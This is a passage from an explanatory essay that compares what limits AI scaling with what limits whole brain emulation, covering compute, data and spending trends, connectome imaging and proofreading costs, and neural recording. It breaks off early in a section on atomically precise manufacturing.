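| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.44 | 2.13 |
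| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss. The smallest model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8% and the largest about 15%, while a perfect model would give it about 18%. This improvement looks small compared with the experience curves of most technologies, where a hundredfold increase in production cuts the cost by about three quarters. But a small fall in loss may be very valuable, and compute grew fast enough to make up for the small gain from each hundredfold increase.

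The law was useful to developers because they could fit it to small models and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. But it predicts only the loss, not which tasks a model with that loss can do.

An early scaling law could also be badly wrong about the best mix of inputs. Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models on relatively little data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which biased them towards models that were too large. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, had four times the parameters and was trained on about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher and outperformed it on a large range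 of tasks. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher.

The correction made data a much more important input. Under the newer law, a developer needs ten times the text to make good use of a hundred times the compute.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their measurements, the computer scientist Richard Sutton had stated the general idea in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had mostly worked as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power became available, and methods that could use it overtook the hand-built ones. Sutton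 named search and learning as such methods, and his examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Moravec had argued in 1998 that AI's performance followed its computing power, but Sutton's essay was the first well-known statement of the lesson as a general rule for choosing methods. The essay is limited as evidence because Sutton chose fields in which the compute-heavy approach had already won. The lesson also does not specify which general method to use. Recurrent networks are a general learning method too, but they used parallel chips much less effectively than transformers did.

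Sutton attributed the pattern ultimately to the falling cost of computation. That explanation fits the decades he was writing about better than the years since.

### How fast compute and spending have grown

The most widely used figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. About three quarters of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from higher spending. At 1.49-fold a year, cheaper chips alone would have taken 23 years to produce the same 10,000-fold increase.

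Developers spent part of that money on longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and had contributed about a third of all scaling since 2018. This growth can't last long, because developers planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later, with improved chips and methods. If the trend continues, they will reach that limit around 2027 and would then need to add chips faster to keep scaling at the same rate.

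The fivefold trend is less certain for the past year because the leading companies publish little about their training runs. The largest run Epoch AI lists is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Spending on data centres is easier to follow because the largest buyers are listed companies. In late 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast a combined $380 billion of capital spending for the year (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2025). Their guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, but most of the increase is for AI.

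### What better methods bought

Researchers usually measure improvement in methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. By one simple measure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several other estimates of how fast AI methods improve, whose error ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimates vary so much partly because few models have both a published compute figure and comparable test results, and partly because some estimation techniques produce absurd results on small samples. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed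 similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, methods would improve 244-million-fold.

Because of this uncertainty, nobody can say whether compute or methods contributed more. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounted for about 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, but that share falls to about 40% if efficiency grew tenfold.

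The split may not be well defined, because some methods save more compute the more of it a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the smaller changes since 2017, such as better ways of encoding a word's position, gave about the same modest benefit at every size.

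They then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. At that scale, improved methods since the LSTM would give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the switch from Kaplan's mix of model size and training data to Hoffmann's for a factor of 3.7, which left a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Much of what earlier studies had counted as a steady stream of new ideas could therefore be the growing gain from two ideas as developers used more compute.

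Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and their estimates for 2023 lie about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest LSTM run. The usual statistical estimates are not much of a check, because they assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its main method makes this assumption and leaves the question for later work. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so they left out the transformer's advantage in running on many chips at once, which also grows with the number of chips.

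*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute was used to develop them. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight modern GPUs, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, which is more reassuring for anyone short of chips than the other result. The two results are compatible, because researchers may be able to invent a method with little compute and still need a very large run to get most of the benefit, or to find out that there is one.

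Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han trained small models that combined each year's public model designs with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. The newer collections cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer designs only 3.7-fold. Patel and Han do not conclude that work on model design was unimportant, because many design changes kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot show. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, which can absorb almost any text.

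On this evidence, compute deserves more credit for AI progress than a simple split between compute and methods would give it, because it also made the methods more valuable. Progress from methods may therefore slow too if developers can no longer multiply their compute.

### The supply of text

Human-written text was nearly free and easy to use in parallel, which are two of the properties of a scalable input, but its supply grows slowly. People write for other reasons and do not write more when AI developers run short, whereas customers who want more compute can order it.

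Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will have used them up between 2026 and 2032. The scaling law gives a rough check. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes about 0.3D² operations, so a single run through all 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 54 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that level around the beginning of 2028.

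The text could run out earlier or later than this. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han estimate that this overtraining reaches up to a hundred times the recommended ratio, which would use up the text much sooner. Developers can also delay the date by training on the same text several times, although dozens of repetitions work less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

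One way around the shortage is synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. An early relative was DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and needed only 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. If synthetic data works well in general, developers can turn compute into data, and data becomes about as scalable as compute. Companies already use synthetic data widely, but there is little public evidence on how far it can extend a fixed stock of human text. Patel and Han did not test this and regard it as a crucial open question.

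Reinforcement learning is another way to turn compute into training material. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers have used it since 2024 to build "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The early ones matched the benchmark results of ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites.

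It also has limits. Each attempt is long, and a transformer has to write it one token at a time, although it can make many attempts in parallel. People also have to build the tasks and the scoring programs, and the largest companies spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments. Above all, the score has to arrive quickly. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but a business decision may take months to show results, and a drug trial may take years. For such work, a long trial cycle is as much of a problem for AI as for any other technology.

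*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers a version of this objection, that AI would need millions of worked examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data will slow progress without stopping it. This is an argument about what future systems could do, and no experiment has yet tested it at the relevant scale.

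### Memory, power and chip factories

Compute has recently looked less scalable than its history suggests. Chips still deliver more performance per dollar each year, but the rental price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which only a few companies make. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported that Samsung expected the memory shortage to worsen in 2027. Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in 2026 partly because component prices had risen, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Some of the growth in spending therefore pays for higher prices rather than more computing.

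A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, also takes about two years to build. Microsoft had money available, but in October 2026 it cut its forecast by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that it did so because its suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the buildings and equipment were not ready.

Chip manufacturing expands even more slowly than data centres. An advanced chip factory costs well over ten billion dollars and takes several years to build and bring into full production. A developer can quickly order a million chips only because other companies started building the factories years earlier. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and each wafer of chips takes months to go through hundreds of steps.

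AI developers have avoided much of this delay by taking a larger share of what the factories already produce. Among users of AI chips, the largest developers are also taking a growing share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year while the world total tripled. If the two largest developers started with a fifth of the total and both trends continued, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

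Investors have already become nervous. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than the cash their businesses generated, according to a Reuters analysis (summarised by Financial Express in *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*). Analysts still expected the largest data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 (Mint, *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*). But 52% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America in November expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months (PYMNTS, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*).

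*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) judged it plausible that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency would keep growing at near their historical rates for about five years. Based on 2026 supply figures, that growth looks possible for the next year or two but difficult to sustain by 2030 unless AI earns enough to pay for it.

Under the scaling law, a slowdown in spending would greatly delay progress but not stop it. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers get a hundred times as much in just under three years, which halves the avoidable loss. If the budget for the largest training run stopped growing and only the chips improved, at 1.49-fold a year, the same gain would take eleven and a half years. Budget growth therefore matters more than falling compute prices, though this comparison does not show whether those budgets caused AI's success or resulted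 from it.

### AI in late 2026

AI has kept improving through these shortages. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, the recent gains came without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more likely explanation than larger training runs.

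This partly supports Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist. In an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. But reinforcement learning and synthetic data also use a lot of compute, so moving away from ever larger training runs on web text has not made compute less important.

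AI has clearly arrived, if arrival means that people can afford to use it. ChatGPT probably has close to a billion weekly users. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

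Whether AI already counts as transformative is disputed. People who think it does can point to how quickly it has spread, to investment that Epoch AI puts at close to 3% of American GDP, and to AI's growing part in its own development. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though the figure has been rising.

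The investment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows what companies expect AI to earn, not what AI has changed. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at the wider range of work the economy depends on. However, a transformation can take a long time to show up in growth figures. Output per person in Britain rose only gradually for decades after the first cotton mills, so even if national accounts had existed in 1790, an economist could easily have missed the industrial revolution in them.

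AI is the only one of the old rival technologies that hundreds of millions of people use and whose sales help pay for its next generation. By late 2026, though, it had not yet changed society as much as the industrial revolution did.

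## What limits whole brain emulation?

Brain emulation projects could use hardware whose development AI companies have paid for, but their other inputs come from neuroscience laboratories. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed those inputs seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and concluded that brain models remain "severely data-constrained". According to its short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

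Whole brain emulation needs two kinds of data. Wiring data is the connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses (junctions) between them, which researchers get from dead tissue. Activity data is a record of which neurons fire and when, which researchers can get only from a living animal. More money would speed up the collection of wiring data far more than activity data.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the closest thing to a controlled test of this finding. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that one 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. So researchers have had the wiring diagram and the computing power for almost forty years, but they still have no faithful emulation of the worm. The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began in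 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but it does not yet find food by smell or learn from experience.

OpenWorm's builders lacked activity data. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes at a time. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of its ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so the builders had to infer the rest from other species.

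The worm shows that a complete wiring diagram and plenty of computing power are not enough to emulate a brain, though it is an imperfect test. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, which makes individual neurons hard to follow, and few of its neurons fire in the all-or-nothing way that most brain models assume. In addition, very few people have worked on the problem.

### Running the emulation

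Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip is fast enough, but even those with the most memory hold only 288 gigabytes, so researchers would have to divide the model among several. Schons estimates that a mouse brain would need about 20 chips and a human brain 20,000. AI developers already run clusters several times that size.

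In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mostly because the chips had to wait for messages from one another. Moravec had the same trouble with his Connection Machine in 1992. More chips therefore help only if the links between them also improve.

Emulation could also require much more computing if simple models of neurons prove inadequate. A model that tracks each neuron's ion channels can need a hundred times as much computing as the most basic kind. Even so, computing is the part of emulation that has benefited most from spending outside the field. The Fudan group had enough hardware to attempt a human-sized model, but had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan with three-millimetre resolution.

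### Preserving and cutting the tissue

To map a brain, technicians pump preservatives through it as the animal dies, then remove, stain and slice it. For electron microscopy, the slices are typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. In expansion microscopy, a newer method that dates from 2015, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water. The gel stretches the tissue, routinely by 4 to 16 times in each direction, so that an ordinary light microscope can make out the synapses. A human brain expanded 16 times in each direction would fill about five cubic metres.

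One expansion protocol takes four to five days, and more money does not speed up the chemistry. But a laboratory with enough baths and staff can treat thousands of pieces at once, so the delay is trivial compared with the time needed for imaging. The main difficulty is quality, because large brains are harder to cut cleanly and losing a section breaks every neuron that passed through it. Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers who later find they failed to label an important molecule have to start again with another brain.

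### Microscope-years

Imaging a mouse brain at the resolution needed to trace neurons would take one of the fastest electron microscopes about 80 years. The brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At this resolution, each voxel (the three-dimensional version of a pixel) is a cube 10 nanometres across, so the brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of them. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, image up to 200 million voxels a second. At that rate, one microscope would need 2.5 billion seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues give an equivalent estimate of four years for twenty microscopes.

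A human brain, at about 1,200 cubic centimetres, is 2,400 times as large. It would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

Both figures are on the optimistic side because the calculation uses a speed of 200 million voxels a second, the top of the microscopes' effective range of 100 to 200 million. Another estimate in the report, scaled up from an Allen Institute project, is that 40 to 50 microscopes would take five years to image one mouse brain, or 200 to 250 microscope-years.

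Expansion microscopy might be much faster than electron microscopy. One such method, LICONN, imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, on a standard laboratory microscope that read about 17 million voxels a second. At that rate a human brain would take 890,000 microscope-years, longer than electron microscopy would take. But another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, reads 946 million voxels a second, 56 times as many. If someone combined LICONN's tissue preparation with ExA-SPIM's speed, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

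Nobody has built that combination, so the 16,000 is best read as a design target. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at an effective resolution of about 250 nanometres, compared with 20 for LICONN. ExA-SPIM's developers are working on a new lens that, with more expansion, should resolve 50 to 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse.

Few large jobs can be divided among machines as well as brain scanning. In the formula T = S + P/N, the serial part S is a few days of chemistry and the divisible part P is thousands of years of imaging, so with 16,000 suitable microscopes (N) the imaging would take a year. This counts against the simplest version of the inputs explanation, that AI won because its inputs could be used in parallel, since scanning easily meets that condition too. Scanning does badly on price and on the growth of supply. Going ten times as fast takes ten times as many microscopes, only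 a handful of facilities own several of the fastest ones, and no large outside industry creates demand for them as video gaming did for the chips used in AI.

Images of a whole human brain at 10 nanometres would also need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of storage, about an eighth to a sixth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. However, one compression method has shrunk this kind of data up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, so a well-funded project could probably store the images.

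### Tracing the neurons

Software then has to follow each neuron from image to image. One millimetre of nerve fibre crosses 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing, so even rare mistakes add up. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons, and human proofreaders look for and correct these errors.

People traced the first worm connectome entirely by hand, with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in total in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Tracing a fruit fly neuron by hand took 11.2 hours in 2018. A few years later, correcting a computer's tracing took 19 minutes per neuron. Mouse neurons are much harder, since proofreading the local branches of a single large cell in the cortex can take 40 hours.

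Schons calculates that a billion-dollar project could map a whole mouse brain if the price fell to $10 per neuron, and a human brain if it fell to $0.01. (He rounds down slightly. The figures are $14 for a mouse brain's 70 million neurons and 1.2 cents for a human brain's 86 billion.) A fall from $16,500 to $100 in about forty years averages about 12% a year. If that rate continued, the price would take another seventy years to reach a cent.

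Even this is too optimistic, because the price per neuron that laboratories have reached for small animals doesn't carry over to large ones. By the report's figures for brain volume and neuron count, a mouse neuron takes up about 25 times as much tissue as a fruit fly neuron, and a human neuron about 50 times as much.

The decline has not been steady, however. In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then uses a second network with a wider view to assess whether each result has a plausible shape. Google reported an 84-fold increase in the amount of tissue that can be proofread in a given time. At 12% a year, an 84-fold fall in cost would have taken about 34 years.

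This fits the design-complexity model, in which the component that is hardest to improve comes to dominate the cost. Proofreading made up more than 95% of the cost of electron-microscope connectomes, so cheaper microscopes would have barely reduced the total. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which Schons cites, estimated $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

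Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would need about 7.4 million hours. At about $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, that would cost $74 million, less than the imaging. Without PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain, the same calculation gives $6.2 billion, close to the bottom of the Wellcome range, which suggests that the speed is indeed per hour of proofreader time.

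At the same rate, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. PATHFINDER may therefore have solved the proofreading problem for mice, but it would need to improve perhaps another hundredfold for humans. The result also comes from a preprint and was obtained on unusually good images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still have to confirm it on different data.

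Another approach might avoid most of the proofreading. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, which acts as a barcode. Software can then recognise two pieces of the same neuron even when the stretch between them is missing. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But getting the barcodes into all the cells is hard, because one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

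Tracing neurons is the step where compute has replaced human labour, a scarce input. AI largely made this possible, which is one reason to doubt that emulation and AI were ever entirely separate competitors.

### What a human connectome would cost

Estimates of the cost of mapping a human brain range from a few billion dollars to a hundred billion, and some methods of calculation give far more.

| Basis of the estimate | What it includes | Cost |
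|---|---|---|
| 16,000 expansion-microscopy set-ups, not yet built | Microscopes only | $3–4 billion |
| Schons, first human connectome | Whole mapping process, scaled up from a mouse | About $100 billion |
| 38,000 electron microscopes, each used for five years | Purchase and maintenance | $38–770 billion |
| Electron microscopes at current hourly costs | 1.7 billion hours of imaging | $1.7–8.4 trillion |

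Only Schons's figure is a published estimate of the whole job. The others are the microscope-years multiplied by prices in the report. Those prices are $175,000 to $250,000 for an ExA-SPIM system, $0.5 million to $10 million for an electron microscope plus about the same amount for maintenance, and $1,000 to $5,000 per hour of electron microscope use.

The lowest figure is low because it assumes a microscope that doesn't exist and leaves out staff, chemicals, storage and proofreading. Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and he multiplied that by roughly a thousand, which is close to the ratio of neurons in human and mouse brains. But imaging cost depends on volume, and the ratio of volumes is 2,400, so his method may understate the cost by half or more. The trillion-dollar figure is unrealistic because it assumes that somebody would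 hire 190,000 years of microscope time at today's laboratory rates.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about which equipment will exist and how cheaply factories could mass-produce it. The lower cost estimates are well within what large technology companies now spend on data centres in a year, so more funding could plausibly solve the wiring problem, even for a human brain.

### Recording a living brain

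One limit on whole brain emulation is the lack of activity data. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as "whole-brain" if it tracks at least 90% of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and no one has done this for any species. The closest is the transparent larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, little more than 1% of the total, sampled twice a second.

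The main obstacle is the physical difficulty of recording neurons in a living brain. Researchers usually engineer neurons to glow when active and watch them through a microscope, but brain tissue scatters light, so individual cells can't be seen below about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper, but each probe records only hundreds or a few thousand cells and damages tissue as it goes in. During operations on human patients, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons from a single probe for ten to twenty minutes. The report describes recording a complete human brain at the level of individual neurons as "permanently out of reach".

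More equipment doesn't help much with recording a living brain, because the work can't be divided up as scanning can. A hundred microscopes can each image a different piece of one dead brain, but they can't all image the same living one. A laboratory could record a hundred mice instead, but each brain would be wired differently. Combining the recordings might show how mouse neurons behave in general, though not how any particular brain works.

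Sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times the current record. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. By comparison, AI developers have increased their training compute fivefold per year. At fivefold per decade, a full mouse recording is 55 years away and a human one about a century. Progress since 2008 has been faster, roughly a hundredfold in seventeen years, which would shorten the wait to 33 years for a mouse and 59 for a human. Both extrapolations assume that researchers find a way around the scattering of light in brain tissue.

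Eth argued in 2017 that emulation would need nanoscale probes inside living brains. This now looks too pessimistic about mapping structure, because expansion microscopy can show where particular proteins sit at a synapse in dead tissue. But his argument has held up well for recording activity. The only technology that Zanichelli and colleagues think might do this across a whole mouse brain is "neural dust", a speculative system of tiny implanted sensors.

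### Predicting activity from structure

If researchers can't record neural activity across a whole mammalian brain, they will have to predict how its neurons behave from their structure and molecules. The plan is to learn this relationship in small animals, where researchers can record the activity as well, and then apply it to larger ones.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu, one of the report's authors, and his colleagues turned the fly connectome into a model of more than 127,000 neurons. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, and took everything else from the wiring diagram, earlier measurements, and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but most of the tests concerned two well-studied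 circuits, for feeding and grooming, and the rest of the simulated brain was silent unless stimulated.

In worms, by contrast, signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict. Researchers activated neurons one at a time with light and measured the response of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The routes differed because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with. Worms may depend on these chemical signals more than flies do. The two results suggest that wiring can predict a brief response in a known circuit, but there is much less reason to think it can predict what a whole brain does over an hour.

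Fitting a more detailed model is hard because each neuron has so many adjustable values. Schons estimates that even a simple neuron has 100 to 10,000. Different combinations of values can produce the same activity, so passive recordings may not show which combination is right, and researchers have to interfere with neurons and see what changes. The connectome reduces the number of experiments by showing which neurons are directly connected. Only about one in ten thousand pairs of fly neurons are, so if researchers can safely ignore the other pairs, they need about ten thousand times fewer experiments.

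More data seems to improve the models in a regular way, resembling the scaling laws of AI. One group trained networks to predict neural activity in worms from recordings of 284 animals and found that doubling the data cut the error of its best-scaling type of model by a factor of about 1.57. The group estimated that highly predictive models would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. AI developers who needed more data could collect text that people had already written, but each new worm recording requires a session at a microscope.

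Matched data, with activity and wiring from the same animal, is the most useful kind and the slowest to get. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain. According to Schons, the work took hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million from 2019 onwards. When he wrote, the team was still proofreading the connectome and expected to finish it in 2026.

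### How synapses change

A connectome shows a brain at one moment. In a living animal, synapses grow stronger or weaker within seconds or hours, and over days and weeks neurons form new connections and lose old ones. These changes, known as plasticity, are how the brain learns. The fly model keeps all its connections fixed, so it can reproduce a fly's response to sugar but not how a fly learns where sugar is.

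To add learning, a modeller needs the rules by which synapses change. In the best-known rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. This rule fails to reproduce what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies. Modellers have proposed more elaborate rules, some of which track the flow of calcium into the cell, but the long-term changes involve chains of molecular reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue.

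The methods that show a synapse in full detail also destroy it, so nobody can map a whole circuit, let the animal learn something, and map the same circuit again. Researchers can instead study small groups of living cells, or compare animals that have learned a task with others that haven't. They can run many such experiments at once, but they have to wait a week to observe a change that develops over a week, and they need the results to choose the next experiment, so the trial cycle is long, which makes the input hard to scale.

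It is unclear how much work remains. If all neurons of a given type follow the same few rules, researchers would need to discover them only once, perhaps for much less than the price of a human connectome, and could use them in every later emulation. If the rules also depend on hormones, sleep and the chemical state of each cell, finding them could take an enormous number of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs, including whether it needs the brain's non-neuronal cells and the direct electrical links between neurons.

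This weakens the old argument that emulation was the predictable route because it needed no new theory. Sandberg and Bostrom were right that one could list the missing pieces, but one of those pieces was "the local rules by which the parts change", and nobody knew how long it would take to work them out. Those rules matter for the economy Hanson imagined, since an emulated worker who can't form memories would forget the morning's instructions by the afternoon. An emulation with fixed connections might still be valuable to scientists, and it could count as a first demonstration of the technology without being close to transformative.

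### Dates

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these budgets and dates optimistic, and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which puts the human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. His budget for it is also lower than the $100 billion he gives for a first human connectome alone. The connectome figure uses current equipment prices, so the emulation budget seems to depend on those prices falling.

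These estimates come from someone who wants the field funded, and he based them on trends and conversations with experts. He doubts that advanced AI would speed up every stage, because much of the work involves handling tissue in steps that depend on one another. The first emulations would probably be built from many people's data and lack any particular person's memories.

Even so, the early end of Schons's range is close to the "very roughly mid-century" that Bostrom gave in 2014. By that standard, emulation is not far behind schedule, and AI leads more because of its own fast progress than because emulation has been delayed. But Schons's dates depend on far larger budgets than the field has ever had. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the apparent shortage of data may be partly due to a shortage of people to collect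 it.

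## What limits atomically precise manufacturing?

Mapping a brain is slow, but many microscopes can run in parallel. Atomically precise manufacturing would need far more parallel work, and nobody has built even one of the machines to do it. These machines would rely on mechanosynthesis, which means forming chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. The most advanced experiments so far have placed a few carbon atoms at a time.

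### Drexler's targets

In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated what a mature system might achieve. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field in the mid-2010s, lists his targets. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. The whole system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and could double its stock of equipment in the same time.

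Suppose each operation adds two carbon atoms. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so building a kilogram takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A single device performing a million operations per second would need about 800 billion years. Finishing in 10,000 seconds requires 2.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ such devices working at once.

The targets also limit the devices' size. In 10,000 seconds, one device would place about 20 billion atoms, enough for a cube of diamond half a micrometre wide. For the factory to copy itself in that time, each device and its share of the frame, power supply and cooling can together contain no more than 20 billion atoms.

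The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group led by Freitas and Merkle, says a working factory would need four capabilities: mechanosynthesis, automated assembly of the finished parts, millions of assembly lines running in parallel, and software for designing the machines. The group has made the most progress with computer simulations. In 2007 it finished a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine kinds of tool, including the reactions for reloading the tools. Experiments have progressed much more slowly and still concern only mechanosynthesis.

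### The inverted microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle across a surface, about a nanometre or less above it. A small current flows across the gap and changes steeply with distance, which lets the microscope map individual atoms. The needle can also move atoms, but it is a poor chemical tool because researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at its tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment.

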